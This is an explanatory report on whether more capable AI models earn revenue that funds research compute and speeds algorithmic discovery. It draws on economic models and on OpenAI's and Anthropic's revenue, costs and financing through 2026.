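# How better AI models pay for more research computing, and whether that speeds the discovery of new algorithms

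## What is the claimed loop from better models to faster discovery?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, depend on computing power, or compute, which people measure in arithmetic operations, chips, electricity or dollars. They need it to train models and run them for customers. They also need it for research, because the surest way to test a new training method is to train a model with it. A better model sells for more uses, the income pays for more compute, some of that compute goes to researchers, and the methods they find make the next model better. Economists call this an economic feedback loop, or economic loop for short.

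The claim has four links:

1. A model gets better at work it could already partly do, and more buyers have a use for it.
2. Revenue rises, and so does investment from people who expect more revenue.
3. The developer spends part of the money on compute for research.
4. Researchers test ideas sooner and scale up the good ones sooner, and the resulting algorithms improve the next model.

### From a better model to more research compute

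The loop starts with a quantitative capability gain, meaning that a model does the same kinds of task better, for longer or more reliably. Suppose a programming model finishes an hour-long job correctly nine times in ten, where its predecessor did so six times in ten. Redoing the older model's four failures may have cost a customer more than its six successes saved, while a customer of the newer model may come out well ahead. The improvement enlarges the addressable market, which is the total spending the product could win if every buyer it can serve bought it, though actual sales may fall short of that.

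To compare models over time, analysts often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. The index is useful for drawing trends, but it doesn't measure how many dollars a point is worth.

News about AI companies' income usually gives a run rate, which is current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it booked only $5 billion over the past year. The two figures can differ greatly in a fast-growing business, and only the booked revenue has already paid for chips. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, allowed for developers reinvesting what their products earn and for impressive demonstrations attracting outside investors. Investors can pay years before customers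 do, so compute may grow before sales do, and it may stop growing if investors lose confidence.

The money buys two kinds of compute. Inference compute runs trained models, for customers or for the company's own researchers. Research compute is used to develop models, and includes experiments, the generation of training data, models that the company never releases, and the final training runs that produce the weights (the learned numbers) of released models. All research compute other than final training runs is called experimental compute. Faster discovery depends on how the company divides its spending among these uses. If it spent all its extra revenue on serving customers, it would grow without discovering anything faster, and if it put it all into a bigger final run, it would get a better model but no new method.

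### What an algorithmic improvement is, and why testing one costs compute

An algorithmic improvement is a change of method that gets more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less. The change can be to the model's design, the training procedure, the data preparation or the code that controls the chips. *What if Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as software advances, along with better-run research and new paradigms.

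Some kinds of algorithmic improvement soon reach a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classifies FlashAttention, which computes one of a language model's central steps with less traffic to and from the chip's memory, as an optimization. Optimizations can go no further once they use a chip's full capacity, so a low-level routine that runs at 50 percent of a chip's potential can at most double in speed. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude.

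Mixture-of-experts models are an example of an improvement in design. A "dense" language model uses all its parameters (the numbers set in training) on every token, or word fragment. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters among sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. At a ratio of 1:8, the model uses one parameter in eight for each token. It can therefore have far more parameters for the same number of operations, so a developer can train a better model with less compute.

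Mixture-of-experts models need more training data than dense ones. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) cites a January 2025 comparison in which, when trained in the most compute-efficient way, they needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models at 1:8, and about six times as many at 1:32. This doesn't matter in a small trial, where text is plentiful, but it may determine whether the design is worth using in a run large enough to use up most of the available text.

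Testing therefore takes a lot of compute. To judge a new method fairly, researchers train two models that differ only in that method and compare them. One comparison shows the method's effect at only one size, so they repeat it at several sizes and extrapolate to the size they care about. If a laboratory trains pairs at four sizes, each using ten times as much compute as the last, the largest pair uses nine tenths of the total. Skipping that pair saves most of the compute but loses the result closest to the real run. This matters most for scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage over a rival grows with the size of the training run, because small trials make them look useless. How well small trials predict the results of large ones is unsettled. Chan and colleagues note that low-compute experiments may reveal little about frontier scales, but also that researchers already extrapolate from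 very small experiments and may learn to do it better.

More research compute could therefore let researchers run more trials at once, run the large pair they would otherwise skip, or move a promising method into a full-sized model without waiting for chips to come free.

### Measuring the links

Algorithmic efficiency measures improvements of this kind. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so doubling it halves the compute required. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released the model, and 2026. This is a narrow benchmark because GPT-2 is small and old, and a method may be more or less useful for frontier models than for a model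 of that size.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles both has four times the effective compute. Davidson breaks it down further, into the product of software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add. More money raises effective compute directly, by paying for a larger training run, and indirectly, by paying for research that improves software. Only the indirect effect involves discovery. If a company's models improve after a funding round, a larger run could explain the whole improvement.

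Some gains don't fit neatly into the product. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists post-training enhancements as a separate source of progress. Examples include teaching a finished model to use tools, or generating several answers and choosing among them. Many of these enhancements use more inference compute on each question, and they improve the system without changing the size of the original training run.

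The strength of a link is measured by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more experimental compute, with the same researchers, sped up algorithmic improvement by 0.4 percent, the elasticity would be 0.4. Holding the other inputs fixed matters because companies that buy more chips usually hire more people in the same year, so simply comparing spending with progress would attribute the new hires' contribution to the chips.

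Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Elasticities of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.5 give a strength of 0.2. One weak link therefore weakens the whole loop however strong the others are, so rapid revenue growth cannot make up for experiments from which researchers learn little.

### Where the idea comes from

The theory is older than the AI companies. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones modelled the production of ideas in much the way that other economists modelled the production of goods, with research labour as an input and the existing stock of ideas as another. Cunningham and colleagues carry this over to AI by letting the stock of ideas, A, stand for algorithmic efficiency. In the usual form, the improvement made in each period is

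Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is research labour, λ is the elasticity of new improvement to that labour, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the stock grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive, which is the usual finding in other industries, the growth rate falls as A rises unless L rises too. A fixed research effort yields slower and slower progress. Steady progress needs growing inputs, and somebody has to pay for them.

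Jones's equation does not include compute, but experimental compute can be an input to research alongside labour, and a company whose products sell can buy more of it. On this view, the economic loop may keep progress from slowing even if it never makes progress faster than before.

Davidson's 2023 report, which centres on compute, asks how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to automating all of them. He calls this period takeoff. In his simulation, research spending improves software, but a shortage of compute for experiments can slow that improvement. Investment grows faster once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. Davidson estimated an overall growth rate for this surge and put it into the model, rather than deriving it from sales or investors' behaviour, so the first half of the loop was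 an assumption. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances further research.

### The economic loop and the core loop

That paper describes the economic loop alongside a technological one, in which better technology makes research more productive. In the AI version, which is the core loop, better models do or speed up AI research, and that research produces better models.

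The same model can drive both loops. Suppose a company releases a model that writes software well. In the economic loop, a bank pays for the model, and the company spends the money on chips that its researchers use to try a new mixture-of-experts design. In the core loop, the company's own engineers have the model write the code for that trial, which takes a day instead of a week. If the company didn't sell the model, the economic loop would stop unless investors provided the money, but the core loop would continue. If it barred its own staff from using the model, the core loop would stop and the economic loop would continue.

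The two loops depend on different abilities. Customers pay for broad usefulness, while the core loop needs only the skills that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, in which models become extremely good at finding more efficient algorithms without becoming much more useful to the wider economy. Such models would strengthen the core loop but add little to sales. A model could also be very good at answering customers' letters but no help to a research team.

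They also differ in speed. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. A company can rent existing chips sooner, but someone must eventually build the extra ones.

Part of the core loop depends on the economic loop, because models that do research run on inference compute that customers help pay for. The economic loop can also improve models without new algorithms, since revenue pays for larger training runs and more data. Together, the loops could produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in capability that keeps speeding up without growth in any outside input, only if their combined strength passes a threshold.

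### Why forecasters care

Much of the interest in the claim comes from an argument about when human-level AI will arrive. Some researchers think large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never reach it, however far companies scale them. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks these models are built on. Many people conclude that human-level AI must be a long way off.

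Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even a sceptic about language models should give human-level AI a fair chance of arriving around 2030. The essay applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its simplest form, the chance that it lasts more than another x years is t / (t + x). The transformer, the design underlying language models, dates from 2017, nine years before the essay, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. The essay dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a one-in-four chance of an advance that large within about five years.

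Compute matters at the next step, when a new method is scaled up. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and the essay attributes most of that time to scaling up. That work is now done, and sales of language models would already have paid for the data centres, so a company that found a new method in 2030 could give it enormous amounts of compute almost immediately.

The economic loop adds a bolder claim, that the money also shortens the search for a new method by paying for the experiments researchers need to find it. The essay relies less on this claim. It predicts that the growing number of researchers will bring the next paradigm sooner, but it also concedes that companies will not risk new paradigms while the present one still rewards scaling. More money does not help a company find a new paradigm sooner if it isn't looking for one. Davidson's framework does not help here,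 because it assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging the present kind of system. Effective compute has the same limit, because it compares how much compute different methods need to reach the same capability. If the present methods could never reach that capability with any amount of compute, the ratio is undefined.

Belief in the loop can lengthen forecasts as well as shorten them. Lindy's law counts only calendar years, but if discovery depends on research compute, a year in which compute triples should count for more than a year in which it barely grows. Nesov estimated in 2025 that the compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and that growth would fall to about 1.4-fold, the pace at which chips get cheaper, once budgets stopped rising. He expected this slowdown around 2029 unless AI had become a transformative commercial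 success. According to a comment under *A Bear Case: My Predictions Regarding AI Progress*, this makes decisive advances more likely before about 2030 than after it, to the extent that scaling contributes to them. Someone who accepts that should expect a longer wait if 2030 passes without such an advance.

The loop works only if each of its links holds. Do more capable models earn more, or do rivals compete the gain away by lowering prices? How much of the money from customers and investors goes to research, and how much to serving customers? Does extra research compute produce results sooner, when a long training run takes months whatever the budget? And if results do come sooner, are they new kinds of algorithm or more efficient versions of existing ones?

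## Do more capable models earn more money?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell far more than they did when their models were weaker, and how customers choose what to buy gives good reason to expect this. It is less clear how much of the growth came from better models, because in the same years prices fell, sales teams grew and the public learned what chatbots were for. Rivals can also reduce what a better model earns by selling something nearly as good for less.

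### How a small gain opens a market

A buyer deciding whether to use a model compares its cost with the cost of having a person do the whole task. The model's cost includes its fee, the time someone spends checking the result, and the time someone spends redoing the task when the result is wrong. Write H for the cost of doing the task by hand, c for the cost of checking, m for the model's fee and p for the chance that the model gets it right. Using the model is cheaper if

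m + c + (1 − p) × H < H

which rearranges to m < p × H − c. The right-hand side is the most that the buyer should pay for one attempt.

Suppose that a programmer costs $100 an hour and that checking a model's work on an hour-long job takes 36 minutes, or $60. A model that succeeds six times in ten saves an average of $60 of work per attempt. Checking cancels out that saving, so the buyer should pay nothing for the model. A model that succeeds nine times in ten saves $90, so the buyer should pay up to $30 per attempt.

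Even if checking a model's output costs less than doing the work, the model may not be worth using, because it also costs money to run and sometimes fails. In the example, checking always cost less than the hour of work, but the weaker model was still worthless.

Models can earn more on longer tasks, because checking usually takes a smaller share of the time. An eight-hour job costs $800 by hand, and checking a model's attempt might take two hours, or $200. A model that succeeds one time in four breaks even before its fee, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to $200 per attempt. That is far more than the $30 a developer could earn from a model that succeeds nine times in ten on the hour-long job.

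But mistakes that the checker misses lower the price a buyer should pay. If the checker misses one in five failures by the model that succeeds nine times in ten, and each missed failure costs $1,000 to fix, the most the buyer should pay for the hour-long job falls from $30 to $12. If missed failures cost more than $1,000 each, the model may have no buyers.

Programming is a likely early market because automated tests can check some of the work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so customers who hand over longer tasks also pay more. But a benchmark gain doesn't create a market if it comes on tasks that nobody buys, as in the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider.

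### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

The best evidence on Anthropic's or OpenAI's sales is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 and updated with third-quarter results a week later. An S-1 is the prospectus that a company gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. US rules require auditors to examine its annual accounts, but not its part-year accounts. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so its figures come from executives' statements and from reporters who have spoken to insiders or obtained documents.

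OpenAI's run rates up to 2025 come from a statement by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*. Its latest figure comes from *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times that relies on unnamed people. Anthropic's early figures come from the analyst firm Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and its latest come from company disclosures reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

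| Run rate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion (company statement) | $87 million in January 2024 (analysts' compilation) |
| 2024 | $6 billion (company statement) | $1 billion in December (analysts' compilation) |
| 2025 | over $20 billion (company statement) | $9 billion at year end (analysts' compilation) |
| May 2026 | no figure | over $47 billion (analysts' compilation) |
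| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion (press report) | about $71 billion (company statement) |
| End of October 2026 | no figure | about $81 billion (company statement) |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion (press report) | no figure |

Booked revenue is a firmer but slower-moving measure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's annual figures, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives its recent quarterly ones. For OpenAI, The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* relays a report based on documents the company gave shareholders, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites one unnamed person.

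| Booked revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no figure | $41 million (annual accounts in prospectus) |
| 2024 | no figure | $386 million (annual accounts in prospectus) |
| 2025 | no figure | $4.59 billion (annual accounts in prospectus) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion (press report) | $4.7 billion (calculated from prospectus) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | just under $7 billion (calculated from press reports) | $11.6 billion (prospectus) |
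| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (press report) | $17.0 billion (prospectus) |

Anthropic ended 2025 with an annualized revenue run rate of $9 billion but earned only about half that during the year. ITPro's article confuses run rate with annual revenue, reporting that OpenAI made $20 billion in 2025 when its CFO, Sarah Friar, had given that figure as a run rate.

The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Anthropic's lead is therefore partly due to accounting, though none of these sources gives the size of the difference. The companies also calculate "run rate" differently. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews account of Anthropic's method, which multiplies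 the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

A short burst of heavy usage can inflate a run rate, which may explain the outlier in the press reports. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. That would mean about $5.8 billion in September. The whole quarter brought in $10 billion, so July and August would have averaged $2.1 billion each, less than an average month in the previous quarter. A run rate of $50 billion implies about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in July and August, which fits a growing business much better.

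### Ten times the revenue for every 15 points

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used the rule that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If the rule holds evenly along the scale, each point adds about 17 percent to revenue, and revenue doubles every four and a half points.

OpenAI's run rate rose tenfold between 2023 and 2025, from $2 billion to over $20 billion, which fits the rule if the best models gained 15 points in those two years. If they gained 30, under the rule it should have risen a hundredfold, to $200 billion. Anthropic's run rate rose about a hundredfold over nearly the same period, from $87 million to $9 billion. The two companies' combined run rate rose 14-fold. Both were selling models near the frontier, so the slope depends heavily on whose revenue is counted. Anthropic also had far more room to multiply its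 sales because it started with much less revenue.

Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence of causation, because almost any two quantities that grow quickly every year will correlate. Friar said that OpenAI's compute had grown 9.5-fold over the same two years and argued that revenue tracks compute. Revenue might have tracked the number of employees, or of people who had heard of ChatGPT, just as closely. If the economic loop exists, revenue also improves models, and a trend line cannot separate that effect from the effect of better models on revenue.

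Slow adoption could also explain some of the revenue growth. If many firms in 2025 were still working out how to use the models of 2023, revenue would have kept rising for a while even if the models had stopped improving. The chart would make that growth look like a result of whatever improvements came at the same time. Three yearly figures from each of two companies are not enough to rule this out.

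### What happened when new models came out

Launches come closer to a test. A model changes on a particular day, while staff numbers and public awareness change slowly.

OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Its accounts are consistent with that: third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, but the run rate at the end of the quarter was about $50 billion, so sales must have been much higher in the last weeks than in the first. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year and its run rate at the end was about $71 billion, which suggests that its sales had nearly levelled off by September. Its quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent.

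Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of Anthropic's slowdown to how its models compared in quality with its rivals'. He writes that people disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions data-retention issues with another Anthropic model and claims of a seasonal dip. If he is right about model quality, some of the revenue a company gains from a better model comes from its rivals, so the model may raise the industry's total revenue much less than it raises the developer's.

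Price muddies even this comparison, because OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in the same period.

The next launch went worse. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and nearly 20 percent below its own outlook for the quarter. Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, dates the launch to 17 November, so the model can account for only the last two weeks of a two-month stall. A billing error also undercharged many subscribers at first. After OpenAI corrected it, they would reach their usage limits 40 percent faster on one version of the model and 25 percent faster on another. The episode shows that releasing a new version doesn't guarantee more revenue. It is weaker evidence on whether a real gain in capability raises revenue, since users' reactions to GPT-6.2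 were mixed.

### Whether cheaper AI raises total spending

Falling prices are the most direct threat to the link between capability and revenue. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly threefold a year for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. At that rate, if a model takes $90 million of compute to train this year, a rival can match it for about $30 million next year and $10 million the year after. The original developer then has to cut its price or offer something better. According to PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026), a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, though customers who have built a coding tool into their own systems are slower to leave.

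The argument became prominent in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek won attention for its V3 model. V3 matched or beat Meta's large model Llama 3 405B, and was trained with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would now buy fewer chips, but Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would raise spending on compute.

The performance effect is that a better algorithm raises the performance developers can expect from a training run of any given size, which makes a very large run a better investment. This depends on the algorithm still working at large scale. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main innovations, including a more efficient form of attention and changes to its mixture-of-experts design, to work at that scale. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, mostly does not improve large runs. It gives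 more people access to existing capabilities but does little to advance the frontier.

When AI gets cheaper, customers can use it for work they would otherwise have paid people or other suppliers to do, which is called the substitution effect. When the price halves, customers spend 50 percent more in total if they buy three times as much, but 25 percent less if they buy only one and a half times as much. Epoch AI describes this effect using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods as relative prices change. If the elasticity is above one, AI's share of all spending grows as AI gets cheaper, and if it is below one, the share shrinks.

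Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had reached a similar conclusion from the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases its total use. Epoch AI considered the analogy misleading. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total use, and the result in other markets varies. Better irrigation has often increased water consumption, for instance, but better fuel economy mostly saves drivers money. Only data about AI could show whether the paradox applies to it.

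Epoch AI cited spending on AI compute, which grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly improving. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending. It doesn't show that they caused the increase, because two trends can rise together without one causing the other, as with revenue and the ECI.

Epoch AI's own history of computing provides a counterexample. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. As computers got cheaper, the share of US GDP spent on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. That trend reversed after the dot-com crash, and by 2025 the share was about 0.6 percent, although computers had kept getting cheaper.

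The likely explanation is saturation. People gain little from a second mobile phone, so once everyone has one, a cheaper phone mainly saves money. The same could happen with AI if it stays at roughly the level of a chatbot that answers routine questions, because most people will eventually have a good enough one. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this because it could replace labour. Wages make up about 60 percent of US GDP, so if AI could do all the work that people do, spending on compute could grow a hundredfold even without economic growth.

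Given the counterexample, Epoch AI's two mechanisms still raise spending, but only as long as better models keep taking on work that customers now pay people to do. When that stops, efficiency gains start to shrink the market. For the same reason, capability gains matter more to the economic loop than cheaper access to existing capabilities.

Anthropic's accounts show that revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, even though price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Heavier use and other sources of growth must therefore have added about $6 billion, ten times the loss from lower prices. The accounts don't show how much of the extra use the lower prices caused.

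### Few firms, very large bills

Business surveys show much less change than the revenue figures do. In US Census Bureau survey figures available by August 2026, the share of firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent over eight months. The consultancy McKinsey reported that month that 37 percent of companies saw any effect of AI on their earnings, no more than before, even though the share of large companies scaling up AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 percent in a year. If better models were making AI profitable for many more firms, both the share using AI and the share seeing an effect on earnings ought to be rising faster.

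Both surveys count firms, but revenue also depends on how much each firm spends. The Census figure is consistent with rapid revenue growth if existing users are spending far more, as Anthropic's are. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Over the same year, total revenue grew about 13-fold. If the two measures cover the same customers and periods, around two thirds of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it already had.

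The spending is also concentrated. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. About 250 customers had spent at least $10 million over the past year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors about 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. A better model brings in no subscription revenue from the rest unless they start paying.

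The evidence that the money comes mainly from coding is weaker. The Wall Street Journal credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly to its coding tool, Claude Code. According to PitchBook, the tool has 54 percent of the enterprise coding market and $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. That would have been 18 percent of Anthropic's run rate in February 2026 but only 5 percent in May. Programmers can also use Anthropic's models through other companies' products, so coding's share of revenue could be much higher, but these figures don't show that it is.

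The concentration of revenue in a few large customers reconciles that revenue with the surveys, but it also makes the revenue less secure. A firm that sees no effect on its earnings may keep paying for a while in the hope of one, then stop. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies resisting their AI bills and quoted Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, on the "existential" risk of customers moving to cheaper models. Anthropic has warned investors that large customers might reduce their spending or leave. If its five largest customers halved their spending, it would lose about an eighth of its revenue, while the share of US firms using AI would stay the same.

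## Who pays for the compute, and how much of it goes to research?

Customers paid OpenAI $13.07 billion in 2025. The company spent slightly more than that on running its models and on sales and marketing, so nothing was left over for research. Investors covered its research and development budget of $19.18 billion that year.

Better models can pay for more research computing indirectly, through investors. Revenue from the models raises investors' expectations, and the investors' money buys chips. How much research those chips support depends on how the company divides them between customers and researchers.

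### OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025

Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* summarises company documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. The totals match a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue (largely running the models) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
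| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Revenue left after both (calculated) | −$0.06 billion | −$0.16 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Revenue rose by $9.4 billion between the two years, while the cost of serving and winning customers rose by $9.5 billion. The new sales therefore did not directly fund any of the $11.4 billion increase in the research budget.

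OpenAI could have kept some of its revenue for research by spending less on marketing, though its sales might then have grown more slowly. After subtracting only the cost of revenue, it had $5.57 billion left in 2025, equal to 29 percent of its research budget, up from 13 percent the year before. By that measure, customers were getting closer to paying for the research.

OpenAI's research budget pays for staff as well as compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the company's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024, or roughly two thirds of that year's research budget. In 2025, $10.59 billion of the research budget went to Microsoft, which rents data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

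### Revenue as a reason to invest

Investors put up this money because they expect much larger profits later, and current revenue is some of the best evidence they have. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, above its internal target of $10 billion. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which Stan describes as the largest private fundraising on record. That round would have paid for more than six years of research at the 2025 rate of spending.

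Suppose that investors value a company at k times its annual revenue R, and that it sells them a fraction s of its shares. It raises

s × k × R

OpenAI's valuation in March was about 40 times its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. At that multiple, a company that sells a tenth of its shares raises about $4 for each dollar of annual revenue. If a better model added $1 billion to yearly sales, the company could raise another $4 billion for chips this way, long before the added sales had paid for any.

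The multiple can also fall while revenue is rising. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week in the autumn of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The company had just given investors some details of its finances, but technology shares were also falling worldwide, so the details may not fully explain the cut. At the lower valuation, selling 5 percent of the company would raise $75 billion instead of $100 billion.

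Investors also look at how a company spends. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened, and attributed the drop to the contrast between OpenAI's heavy spending on compute and Anthropic's restraint. OpenAI had closed its record funding round weeks earlier. Investors may have been willing to fund one very large expansion while doubting the next.

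### Anthropic's customers now cover most of its research

Anthropic was in a similar position to OpenAI in 2025, with an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion. In the first half of 2026, though, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, partners' fees and marketing, according to calculations from its prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That comes to about $10.8 billion. Compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion, so customers' money covered it and left several billion dollars for researchers' pay and other costs.

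The operating loss for the half-year shrank to $693 million, and Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It then lost $567 million in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) attributes this loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made a profit.

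OpenAI's 2025 accounts therefore reflect one stage of a company's growth, and may not be typical of the industry for long. But even when customers cover a company's current bills, it can hold investors' money in reserve. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held about $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it had spent very little of its investors' money.

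The reserve makes it easier to sign contracts for chips that have not been made yet. Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease about $895 billion of capacity, nearly all of it for compute, and $69.8 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September. The company could meet those payments even if sales stayed at their third-quarter annual rate of $68 billion, but later payments depend on growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the commitments to pay off, and warns that the company could struggle if demand for its coding tool and other products is nearly saturated.

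Customers may pay for this year's experiments, while expectations determine how many chips researchers will have in 2028. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute.

### OpenAI's plan and the suppliers' money

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. The second figure is 43 percent higher, but some of the difference may come from infrastructure, which the February figure did not mention.

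By contrast, OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn, or negative free cash flow, from 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Cash burn is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in. It can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. A partner borrows money, builds a data centre and fills it with chips, and OpenAI pays to use them over the following years. The forecast doesn't include the partner's borrowing.

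If compute costs $856 billion and OpenAI burns $278 billion in cash, customers and partners have to cover the other $578 billion, plus salaries, marketing and all other expenses. The plan assumes that revenue will grow about 77 percent a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. That is much slower than in 2025, when revenue grew 3.5-fold, but OpenAI would have to sustain that rate for four years from a far larger base.

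Some partners are shareholders too. Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, joined the $122 billion round. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists similar ties at Anthropic, where the two largest cloud suppliers are among the top shareholders:

| Supplier | Money into Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment to buy compute |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | at least $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | at least $110 billion |
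| Google | up to $40 billion | about $114.5 billion |

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales, which may raise its share price and make it easier to invest again. These sales are weaker evidence of demand for AI than they appear, because part of the money was the supplier's own. If AI companies disappoint, the supplier loses sales and the value of its investment at the same time.

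The amounts in the table show that the criticism is only partly right. Even if Amazon and Google invested everything they have promised, their money would cover about a third of what Anthropic has committed to pay them. Anthropic has to get the rest elsewhere, and its customers paid it $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The suppliers also get shares for their investment, so they aren't giving their products away.

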